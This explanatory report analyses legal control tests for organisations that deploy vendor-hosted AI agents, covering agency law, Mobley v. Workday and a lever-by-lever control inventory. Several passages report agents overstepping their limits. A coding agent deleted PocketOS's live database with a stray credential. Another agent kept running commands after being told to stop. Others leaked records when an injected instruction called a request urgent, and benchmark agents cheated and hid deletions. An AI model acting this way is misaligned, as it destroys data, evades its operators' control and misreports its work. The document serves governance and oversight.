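# What legal tests of control over contractors require of organisations that run third-party AI agents

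## AI agents supplied by another company, and the four legal tests

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. While a chatbot can tell a student what the refund policy is, an AI agent can open the student's account, work out the amount owed, send the money and write to confirm it. Many organisations rent their agents from a company that hosts the software and keeps changing it throughout the subscription. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% of respondents said that their organisation was at least experimenting with AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest.

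In four bodies of law, the outcome depends on how far one party controls another that does work for it: agency law, the rule on employers' liability known as respondeat superior, the controller and processor rules of EU and UK data protection law, and the school-official exception in US student-records law. Judges and legislators made all four for people and companies. An organisation that runs another company's AI agent has to work out what these tests require when a program does the work and its supplier can change it overnight.

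### A university and its AI agent

In a hypothetical case, a private US university with a campus in Madrid uses a vendor's AI agent for student services. A student in Madrid drops a course in the third week and asks for her money back. The agent reads her enrolment record, checks the date against the refund schedule, refunds part of the fee through the payment system and emails her the result. No staff member sees any of this unless the university has set the agent to wait for approval.

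Each of those powers has its own legal consequences. Reading the record falls under student-records law, because the university takes part in federal student-aid programmes. In Madrid, it also falls under EU data protection law. An email can make a promise that the student relies on, and a refund moves money. The university is private, so it lacks the immunity from suit that protects many state institutions.

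This case is realistic. The University of Arizona ran an AI outreach pilot for the coaches who keep in touch with its online students, and reports a 32-fold gain in outreach productivity. That figure doesn't measure whether more students stayed enrolled, and the university was still waiting for its autumn 2026 retention figures when it published the number. Related projects are under way for its registrar, financial aid office and bursar, which hold the records and the money.

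### Who stands behind the software

Four parties influence what an AI agent does. The *model developer* trains the AI model. The *vendor* builds the agent around that model, connects it to tools, and supplies and updates it. The *deployer*, here the university, uses the agent in its own operations, and the *user*, a student or a member of staff, types the request. One company can be both model developer and vendor, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a business-software company, is more typical. Its customers set up AI agents by filling in templates, and its platform selects the model automatically. At the end of 2025, that model always came from OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product of platform and customer, neither of which can fully control the other's contribution or see into it.

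The Index covers thirty prominent products. Only the leading US model developers and the Chinese companies run their own models, and most of the rest build on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Twenty-three of the thirty are fully closed. The Index excludes products made for a single field, which a student-services AI agent probably would be, so these proportions apply only roughly to the university.

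Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this layering fits poorly with agency law, which pairs one principal with one legal agent. Control over an AI agent is spread across the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training), the vendor's standing instructions, the tools and the safety filters, and the user can neither observe nor modify these. The point is fair but limited, because human delegation also runs through chains of firms and sub-agents, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge, and courts deal with those chains one link at a time. Courts could do the same here, looking first at the university and the vendor, then at the vendor and the model developer.

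### Why a person has to answer

If the AI agent refunds the wrong student, somebody has to bear the loss. The software can't, because it cannot pay damages or appear in court, as the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in an overview from June 2026. Only a legal person can be liable, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe obligations, such as a human being, a company or a government.

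US agency law starts from the same position. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the subject that courts widely treat as authoritative, classes computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them (§1.04, comment e). DeMott, the Restatement's principal drafter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program can be neither principal nor legal agent because it cannot itself hold rights or owe obligations, so it has the same status as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kleinberger's textbook on agency (2011) states the same rule for machines and programs, but confirms that an organisation such as a company can be a legal agent.

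The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on online contracting that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without an individual's review. The term can be misleading. DeMott points out that the Act's definition of "person" excludes such a program and that the official commentary describes it as a tool of the person who uses it.

This view is harder on the deployer than the word "tool" might suggest. An employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee goes off on his own business, which the old cases call a "frolic". DeMott rejects the parallel for software, arguing that a malfunction has the same consequences for the user as a fault in any other instrument, even when neither designer nor user foresaw it. She was writing as the Restatement went to press, about programs that worked within set constraints. Desai and Riedl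 (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, stress that software built on language models has no finite list of possible responses. A typewriter is therefore a poor comparison for a modern AI agent, but the rule still applies however unpredictable the machine is, because it rests on legal capacity.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in a 2011 book that the law would eventually have to grant personhood to sufficiently independent programs. Legislators have so far refused. Idaho ruled out AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars any governmental entity from granting or recognising personhood in artificial intelligence, as well as in land, weather and astronomical objects. Tony Rost criticises these laws in The Regulatory Review's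 *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) because they permanently settle an open scientific question and set no date for review. He accepts the concern behind them, that companies will try to shift liability onto their software, but thinks the laws could address it and still have an expiry date.

Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline liable. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

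English law reaches the same result. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the reasoning from the final statement of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose statements of English law do not bind courts but tend to persuade them. A party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. An AI tool is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it, although an employer may well be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses it.

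### Two meanings of "the contractor"

When a university buys an AI agent, "the contractor" could mean the vendor or the software. The four tests apply directly to the vendor, which is a company, but only by analogy to the software. It can be useful to ask whether the university directs the program as closely as it would direct a clerk, but the program is not an employee whatever the answer. Anyone applying a control test therefore has to state whether they are examining the vendor or the software.

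Lawyers easily switch between treating a software supplier as an agent and treating its software as one. Frankfurt Kurnit's overview does this when it discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit in a federal court in California against a company that supplies software for screening job applicants. The firm reports the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its platform. In the next sentence, the firm writes that Workday's tools could function as the employer's agent, although only the company can be a defendant.

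Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, treat the software as the worker and explicitly assume that whoever delegates to it exercises enough control to trigger vicarious liability. That is a large assumption, because control is usually in dispute, and on the Taskforce's reasoning no amount of it would make anyone vicariously liable for a program. This objection does not affect their separate point that a deployer can be at fault in its own right for choosing an AI agent carelessly or failing to supervise it.

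Desai and Riedl use the analogy more modestly. Agency law requires the consent of both sides and disciplines legal agents through penalties, but software can neither consent nor worry about being sued. They therefore do not apply agency law to programs directly, and instead use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. This seems the right use for a deployer, because the rules for human assistants are a decent guide to the limits an AI agent needs, whoever is liable when those limits fail.

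### What the four tests ask

**Agency law.** A *legal agent* acts for a person or company, the *principal*, by agreement and subject to the principal's control. When an outside lawyer negotiates a settlement for the university, the university is the principal and the lawyer is its legal agent. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to do this, because the manager specified the result and left the choice of courier open.

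The vendor meets the test if it agreed to act on the university's behalf and subject to the university's control. In that case, the vendor's authorised acts bind the university, and the vendor owes the university duties such as loyalty. Otherwise, the vendor owes the university mainly what their contract provides.

**Respondeat superior.** An *employee* is someone whose employer has the right to control the manner and means of the work, such as a clerk who processes refunds according to the bursar's office's procedures. An *independent contractor* agrees to produce a result and decides how to do it, such as an electrician who rewires a lecture hall. An outside lawyer is both an independent contractor and a legal agent. *Vicarious liability* is liability for another's wrong that arises from one's relationship to them, without any fault of one's own. For example, if a groundskeeper employed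 by the university backs its truck into a visitor's car, the university is liable, however carefully it hired and trained him.

The test in §2.04, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, is whether the wrongdoer was an employee acting within the scope of employment. If so, the employer is liable even if it was not at fault. Otherwise, the injured person must generally show that the hirer was itself at fault.

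Under **data protection law**, a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. When the Madrid campus sends salary details to a local payroll bureau, the university is the controller and the bureau is the processor.

The test for the AI agent is whether its vendor handles student data only as the university instructs. If so, the vendor is a processor and the university keeps the main responsibility. If the vendor uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use, and the university needs a legal ground for having given it the data.

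**US student-records law.** The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally bars schools from disclosing education records without the student's consent. It makes an exception for *school officials*, who include academic advisers on the staff and some outsiders, such as a counsellor the university brings in through another firm.

An outside contractor may see the records without students' consent if the university meets certain conditions, including keeping direct control over how the contractor uses and maintains them. Otherwise, the university needs consent or a different exception.

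Control therefore has different consequences in different fields of law. More control over a worker exposes the university to more liability under respondeat superior, but without control the university may be unable to share the records at all under FERPA.

### Three supply arrangements

How much control the university has depends heavily on how it obtains the AI agent. Three arrangements cover most of the range.

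| Arrangement | Who runs the AI agent | On what terms | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The vendor | The vendor's standard online terms | The vendor updates it without notice |
| B | The vendor | A contract that the two sides negotiated | The university uses a pinned version and gets notice of changes |
| C | The university, on an open-weight model | The model's public licence | The university decides whether and when |

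A *pinned version* is a fixed release that the deployer keeps using until it chooses or is forced to switch. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published, so others can download and run it on their own machines.

An organisation that clicks "accept" on a vendor's terms gets arrangement A. Desai and Riedl expect that vendors will often offer AI agents as a service under their own terms, which will probably disclaim perfect operation, as software terms do now. Under A, the AI agent that issues the university's refunds in October may differ from the one it tested in August. Arrangement B prevents this for as long as the vendor supports the pinned version.

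In arrangement C, the contrast case, the model itself is on the university's machines, and no outside company needs to see student records or can change the software remotely. This is different from using a product with open code. Seven of the thirty products in the Index publish the code of the framework around the model, but one of them, Google's Gemini CLI, still depends on Google's proprietary model. Under C, the model developer's only influence is through training, which the university did not direct and cannot easily reconstruct. Because no vendor is involved in daily operation, there is hardly a contractor left to test, and any remaining difficulty comes from the software rather than from another company's control over it.

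## Listing who can instruct, watch, change and stop the AI agent

Arrangements A, B and C specify only who runs the AI agent, and a legal test requires more detail. Control over software consists of a dozen or so separate powers, here called levers, and several companies can hold them at once. Under arrangement A, the university may cap the refunds that the AI agent can issue while the vendor picks the model that works out the amount. Before applying any test, the university needs a list of the levers, with the holder of each and a record that proves it.

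The university can start from a checklist that Baker Botts, a US law firm, wrote for companies that use AI agents. It covers scope, identity, monitoring, override and accountability, and includes questions such as whether anyone can stop the software. The firm assumes that the deployer can put these controls in place, but with a rented AI agent it often can't, because the setting is on the vendor's side. The university therefore has to ask who holds each control as well as whether it exists.

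### Instructions, permissions and approval

The university writes the goals: which students qualify for a refund, what the schedule is, and how the email should read. Students add to these goals whenever they type a request. Under A and B, the vendor's standing instructions also shape every answer. The university normally can't read these instructions, though it can ask to see them when it negotiates arrangement B. Under C, it writes the instructions itself.

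A dated copy of each set of instructions proves what the university told the AI agent to do, provided that the university keeps the copy on its own systems. A copy stored only on the vendor's platform may become unavailable. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced that on 30 November it would shut down the reusable prompts stored on its platform, and told customers to move the text into their own code.

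People outside the contract can also instruct the AI agent, so nobody has exclusive power to instruct this kind of software. A language model processes all the text it receives together, so a sentence in a student's email or an uploaded form can work as a command. Cheong and colleagues cite Shapira and colleagues (2026), who documented AI agents that disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner called a request urgent. In another case, the AI agent identified the need to consult the owner first but complied anyway.

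The university has firmer control over permissions, because under all three arrangements it issues the credentials (passwords or tokens that let a program into another system) for its payment and student-records systems. It can let the AI agent read enrolment dates but not medical notes, and it can cap each refund. It can prove this with a list, taken from the payment system itself, of every live credential with its scope and expiry date. Its control over tool access varies more. Under A, the vendor decides which tools exist and the university switches them on or off, so an update may add a tool that nobody at the university has considered.

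Whether an AI agent waits for approval before acting depends on both the developer and the deployer. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, imagines a user who wants an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send without confirmation. If the reply discloses private information, no single instruction explains the disclosure. The university can check its own agent by submitting a test refund and seeing whether the payment waits for a member of staff to approve it.

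Under A and B, the vendor and the model developer control the safety filters, which block certain requests or outputs. Under C, the university chooses which filters to run, but the refusals that the model developer trained into the weights remain.

### PocketOS: a lever on paper and a lever that works

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent came from the software company Cursor and ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test area separate from the live system, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request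 to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

PocketOS had set the task and written safety rules for the project. Cursor controlled the standing instructions and, as Crane points out, also advertised guardrails for live systems. Anthropic had trained the model. None of these controls prevented the deletion, but limiting the credential could have. Railway decided what its tokens could do, and PocketOS had created this token and left it on disk.

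The two companies disagree about how much choice PocketOS had. Crane created the token to manage web domains and writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation or environment. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, and that this one had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane may still be right about operations, since the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act more than what it can do there. But a token limited to the staging environment would probably have protected the live data.

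Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface through which programs send requests, deleted immediately. Railway later recovered the data. Its changelog, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), records that the API now has the same 48-hour delay. Railway therefore made the most useful repair, although it had neither built nor deployed the AI agent.

Brinsa observes that the AI agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. A written instruction is therefore weak evidence of control, while a limit on a credential is strong evidence. The inventory should still include powers that exist only on paper, because the right to control matters in agency law whether or not anyone uses it. The university should mark each of these powers as untested until somebody has used it and seen the effect.

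### Logs and stopping

After the deletion, Crane asked the AI agent for an explanation and received a list of the rules it had violated, which he calls a confession. It is safer to treat the list as further output, because the model generated a plausible account on request and nothing shows that the account reflects the process that led to the deletion. The request that reached Railway is much better evidence, because Railway is a separate company and can confirm that its system received it.

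The same goes for the university. Under A, the vendor keeps the log of what the AI agent did, and the university sees only what the product displays. Under B, the contract can give the university the full log. In either case, the university's own payment and records systems log every refund and every record opened, and comparing those entries with the vendor's log is the best way to check whether the vendor's log is complete.

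An AI agent may not obey a typed order to stop, because the order is just another instruction. Crane, admittedly an angry customer, recounts a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed that the AI agent should run nothing. The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands, and a member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug in the mode that should have restricted it. A stop button that halts the vendor's software is better, if the product has one. The university can also revoke the agent's credentials, which ends its access even if the vendor doesn't respond, but doesn't recover refunds the agent has already sent.

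Either side can end the service altogether under A and B. A university that wants to leave has to export its logs and settings first, and a vendor that withdraws can leave the bursar's office with half-finished refunds.

### Model versions and notice periods

Software that calls a model must name either an alias, which the model developer repoints to newer releases, or a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that a model ID, unless it is an alias, will refer to the same model for as long as the ID exists. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the company usually moved aliases to a new version within a week of its release, and recommended specific versions for software in live use.

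Model names can be misleading. Until the Claude 4.6 generation, a pinned Anthropic ID ended in a date, and the same name without the date was an alias. Later IDs have no date, so "claude-opus-4-5" is an alias but "claude-opus-4-6" is a pinned version. A vendor's assurance that it has "pinned Claude" is weak evidence, and the university should ask for the exact ID in each task's log.

Pinning a model version works only until the developer retires it. OpenAI publishes minimum notice periods for retirements, as does Anthropic in *Model deprecations*. Some companies that resell access to their models, such as the cloud provider DigitalOcean, do too.

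| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: notice 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: notice 10 November 2026, shutdown 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: notice 5 November 2026, shutdown 1 February 2027 |
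| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice 23 November 2026, retirement 22 January 2027 |
| DigitalOcean, as reseller | 14 days, adjustable to match OpenAI's or Anthropic's dates | |

Sixty days' notice is short for a university. The notice period for Claude Opus 4.5 runs through final exams and the winter break, when few people are available to test how a replacement handles refunds.

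OpenAI's notice periods are longer, but it reserves the right to shorten them for safety or compliance reasons. In summer 2026, its policy promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but the current version does not. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to be generally available, would shut down on 14 January 2027. Its list gives no reason for the shorter period. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum includes a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI can also change the recommended replacement during the notice period. Over the summer, it directed GPT-5 users to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it now directs them to GPT-6.1 Sol, so a vendor that tested early may have tested the wrong model.

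The university may never see these notices. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API, and under A or B that customer is usually the vendor. Anthropic also warns that Amazon sets its own retirement dates for the models on Bedrock, as Google does for the version it manages. To know which date applies, the university has to know which subcontractor supplies the model. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, the automation company Make did tell its customers, in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, that any workflow still using either model would fail after that date.

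Finished products can change faster than the API. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for the time being. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, universities on its Edu plan kept the model until 3 April, but only inside customised assistants called Custom GPTs.

### Changes around the model

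A pinned model is only one part of the AI agent. The vendor can still rewrite the agent's standing instructions, swap a tool or tighten a filter while the model ID in the log stays the same. The university can rely on the agent staying the same only if the vendor also pins its own software, with a release number that covers instructions, tools and filters.

Model developers also remove controls from the models and tools that vendors build on. Anthropic used to let customers adjust temperature and two related settings, which affect how much a model's answers vary between runs. Its API version of 21 October 2026 rejects all three, and Anthropic recommends written prompts instead, so anyone who used a low temperature to keep answers consistent now has to ask for consistency in the prompt. OpenAI gave notice in June 2026 that Agent Builder, its tool for assembling AI agents, would shut down on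 30 November.

Customers are also losing the ability to retrain models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples, and OpenAI long offered it as a self-service product. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that organisations that had never used the product could no longer start. Active customers will lose the ability to train new versions on 6 January 2027, though their existing versions will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. After that date, a vendor that builds on OpenAI's models can shape them mainly through instructions, tools and the choice of model. Under C, the university can retrain the model if it has the staff and computing power. The inventory should also note whether the vendor or model developer may train on the university's logs, because this gives them some control over student data as well as the software.

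An AI model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, says the company did not announce the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good. A refund AI agent that changed in the same way might start granting exceptions to students who pleaded hard enough, and the university would discover this from the refunds in its accounts.

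A government can also force a change that neither party chose. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. A notice period binds the company that promised it but not a government. For nearly three weeks, a vendor that had built on either model had to switch to another or stop, even if its contract with the university guaranteed a pinned version. An open-weight model under C would have stayed on the university's machines, though a government could still forbid its use.

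### How much the choice of model matters

Whoever picks the model also influences how often the AI agent cheats. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One benchmark in the tracker gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one example that recalls PocketOS, an AI agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

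OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences between models from the same company matter more to a deployer, because a vendor can switch between those models without changing supplier. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

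The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between scores mean little. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes the scenarios harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. The scores describe models in Gray Swan's scenarios, and a vendor's instructions, tools and filters could raise or lower the rate for a refund desk. A good score also doesn't carry over to other risks. When Gray Swan hid hostile instructions in material that the AI agent had to read, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, so no deployer should plan on a rate of zero.

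### The university's inventory

The table below shows who can instruct, watch, change and stop the student-services AI agent. The entries under B are based on a contract that provides only a pinned version and notice of changes. Further clauses could shift control towards the university in several of them.

| Lever | A: vendor's standard terms | B: negotiated contract | C: university runs an open-weight model | Record that proves it |
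|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and instructions | University, within the vendor's settings; students through their requests | Same as A | University; students through their requests | Dated copies on the university's own systems |
| Hidden vendor instructions | Vendor | Vendor, with notice of changes | No vendor; university writes all standing instructions | The vendor's text, or its written refusal to share it |
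| Safety filters | Vendor and model developer | Vendor and model developer, with notice of changes | University, apart from refusals trained into the weights | Results of the same test requests before and after each update |
| Permissions and credentials | University | University | University | List of live credentials, with scope and expiry, from the payment and records systems |
| Tool access | Vendor sets the range; university switches tools on or off | Same as A, with notice of new tools | University | Dated list of connected tools |
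| Approval before a refund | University, if the product offers the setting | Same as A | University | A test refund that waits for staff |
| Logs | Vendor; university sees what the product displays | Vendor, unless the contract gives the university full copies | University | Vendor's log compared with the university's payment and access logs |
| Stopping a task | Vendor's software; university can revoke credentials | Same as A | University | A timed test on a dummy account |
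| Model version | Vendor, until the model developer retires it | University, until the vendor or model developer ends support | University | Exact model ID in the log of each task |
| Retraining | Vendor and model developer | Vendor and model developer | University | Release notes; terms on training with customer data |
| Subcontractors | Vendor | Vendor, with notice of changes | University | Dated list that names the model's host |
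| Ending the service | University or vendor; a government order can interrupt it | Same as A, on the contract's terms | University; a government can forbid use | Termination clause and a successful export of logs and settings |

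## Agency law: whether the deployer has a right to control, and what binds it

Under arrangement A, the university holds only a few of the levers in its inventory, mainly its instructions, its credentials and the power to leave. These may be enough for agency law, which requires much less control than the full inventory would give. The vendor could still be the university's legal agent even though the vendor picks the model and writes the hidden instructions.

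Whether the university has to honour what the AI agent tells a student doesn't depend on the vendor's status. If the agent promises a refund in an email from the bursar's office, that promise can bind the university even if the vendor is not the university's legal agent.

### The vendor as legal agent

Agency has four elements under §1.01 of the Restatement. The principal must show that it agrees to the other party acting for it. The other party must act on the principal's behalf, be subject to the principal's control, and agree to the arrangement, in words or by doing the work. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) applies these elements to vendors of hiring software.

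Agreement is easy to establish on both sides. The university agrees when it accepts the vendor's terms and connects the AI agent to its payment system. The vendor agrees by running the service, and under comment d to §1.01 it need not communicate its agreement to the university.

Chang treats the requirement of acting on the principal's behalf as equally settled, because the software serves the employer's hiring goals and not the vendor's. That reason seems insufficient, since a cash register also serves the shop's goals and nobody regards its manufacturer as the shop's legal agent. The Restatement's introduction, which Desai and Riedl quote, is more useful because it describes a legal agent as having power to affect the principal's legal relations, usually with a third party. A vendor running a system that sends refunds and writes to students in the university's name changes what the university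 owes those students, whereas a cash register manufacturer does not change what the shop owes anyone.

The vendor can reply that it supplies a tool and that the university issues the refunds. That reply is convincing if the university wrote every rule and the software merely applies them, but weaker if the vendor's hidden instructions and choice of model largely determine who gets a refund and how much.

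### How little control the definition requires

Desai and Riedl explain that, under comment f to §1.01, the principal must be able to assess the legal agent's performance, give instructions, and end the relationship by revoking authority, and must keep these powers throughout the relationship. The principal can also give instructions after work has begun, which the Restatement calls "interim" instructions. For example, if an outside lawyer is negotiating a settlement for a university, the university can tell her partway through not to offer more than $40,000, ask her for a report, or dismiss her. This is enough control to make her its legal agent, even though the university can't tell her how to read a statute.

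Comment c adds that someone can be a legal agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgement, and that a principal keeps its right to control even if it never uses it. If the contract lets the university order the vendor to hold all refunds above $500, the university has that control even if it has never given the order.

Courts have described the threshold as low. Chang cites *Alfaro-Huitron v. Cervantes Agribusiness* (2020), in which a federal appeals court contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the far more intrusive control that makes a legal agent an employee. The vendor can be under the university's control even if the AI agent is unpredictable. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) cites a passage in comment f stating that control is always incomplete in practice because no legal agent carries out commands perfectly.

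Labels don't determine whether a vendor is a legal agent either. Standard software terms often state that the parties are independent contractors and that the contract creates no agency. Under §1.02, a court doesn't treat such a clause as decisive and asks whether the four elements are present. Even a vendor that is an independent contractor can also be a legal agent. Popular usage isn't decisive under §1.02, so a vendor doesn't become anyone's legal agent by advertising "agents".

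The threshold is low, but it excludes some customers. A magazine subscriber can cancel the subscription, but the publisher is not the subscriber's legal agent, because the subscriber has no right to direct the publisher's work. Under arrangement A, it is therefore doubtful whether the university has a right to instruct the vendor. When the university changes a setting, it could be directing the vendor's work or just using a feature of the vendor's product. The vendor has a decent argument that the university is only using a feature if the standard terms never oblige the vendor to follow a customer's directions.

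### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on AI vendors as legal agents is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. The three main federal statutes in his case all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so Workday can be liable in its own right if it was its customers' agent.

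Judge Rita Lin let that theory proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional employer function of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegation to software from delegation to a person.

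Lin relied partly on *Spirt*, a 1982 case about a company that administered retirement benefits using mortality tables that favoured men. The appeals court considered which function the employer had delegated, not how the administrator calculated benefits. Lin wrote that if software were treated differently, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

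Lin also explained that this rule doesn't cover companies whose software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort its workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's legal agent, and neither is the email provider whose service carries the rejections. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it screened candidates but didn't find them, and the claim that it had intended to discriminate. The surviving claims were for disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent.

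Control plays a small part in this reasoning. Lin cited no Restatement and didn't examine whether the employers could instruct Workday. She discussed control when she distinguished an earlier case that had protected individual supervisors from liability, partly because employers already control them closely. She observed that nobody had alleged that Workday was under its customers' "tight control", so making it liable would not be redundant. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be liable as a legal agent.

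### The case since 2024

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary certification to a nationwide collective for the age claim, so other applicants with similar claims can join the suit. Chang reports that Workday had disclosed about 1.1 billion processed applications for the period, which could make this the largest collective ever certified. The figure counts applications, not people, and Mobley alone accounts for more than 100 of them. Certification doesn't decide whether the software discriminated. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Workday objected that HiredScore ran on a separate platform, but Lin defined the collective by what the software did, such as scoring or ranking candidates.

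By 2026, three more plaintiffs had joined and added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. On 6 March, Lin dismissed part of the new complaint but let the plaintiffs amend it. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little, though some commentators had made much of it. On 27 March, the plaintiffs filed their third amended complaint and Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately.

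Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the ruling that followed on 22 June in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday had argued that its liability under the California statute must depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that a legal agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the statute regulates. The plaintiffs had also added a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it had used the same tools on its own job applicants. Lin struck this out, but only because they had added it without permission. These rulings all concerned allegations, and none found that Workday had discriminated.

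California's civil rights regulators have written the delegation theory into their rules. Since October 2025, the state's employment regulations have defined an "agent" as any person who acts on an employer's behalf, directly or indirectly, to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercises. The definition expressly covers decisions made partly or wholly through an automated system. As Chang quotes it, the definition does not require control, so it is broader than §1.01.

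### Control over documents

A discovery ruling in the same case uses "control" in another sense. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents in its possession, custody or control. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request to make Workday produce the data of people who had applied for jobs with its customers. Favro, in *AI Governance*, explains that control under Rule 34 means a legal right to obtain documents on demand. Workday's subscription agreements gave it no such right. They required it to keep customers' information confidential unless the law compelled disclosure, and let customers go to court to prevent disclosure.

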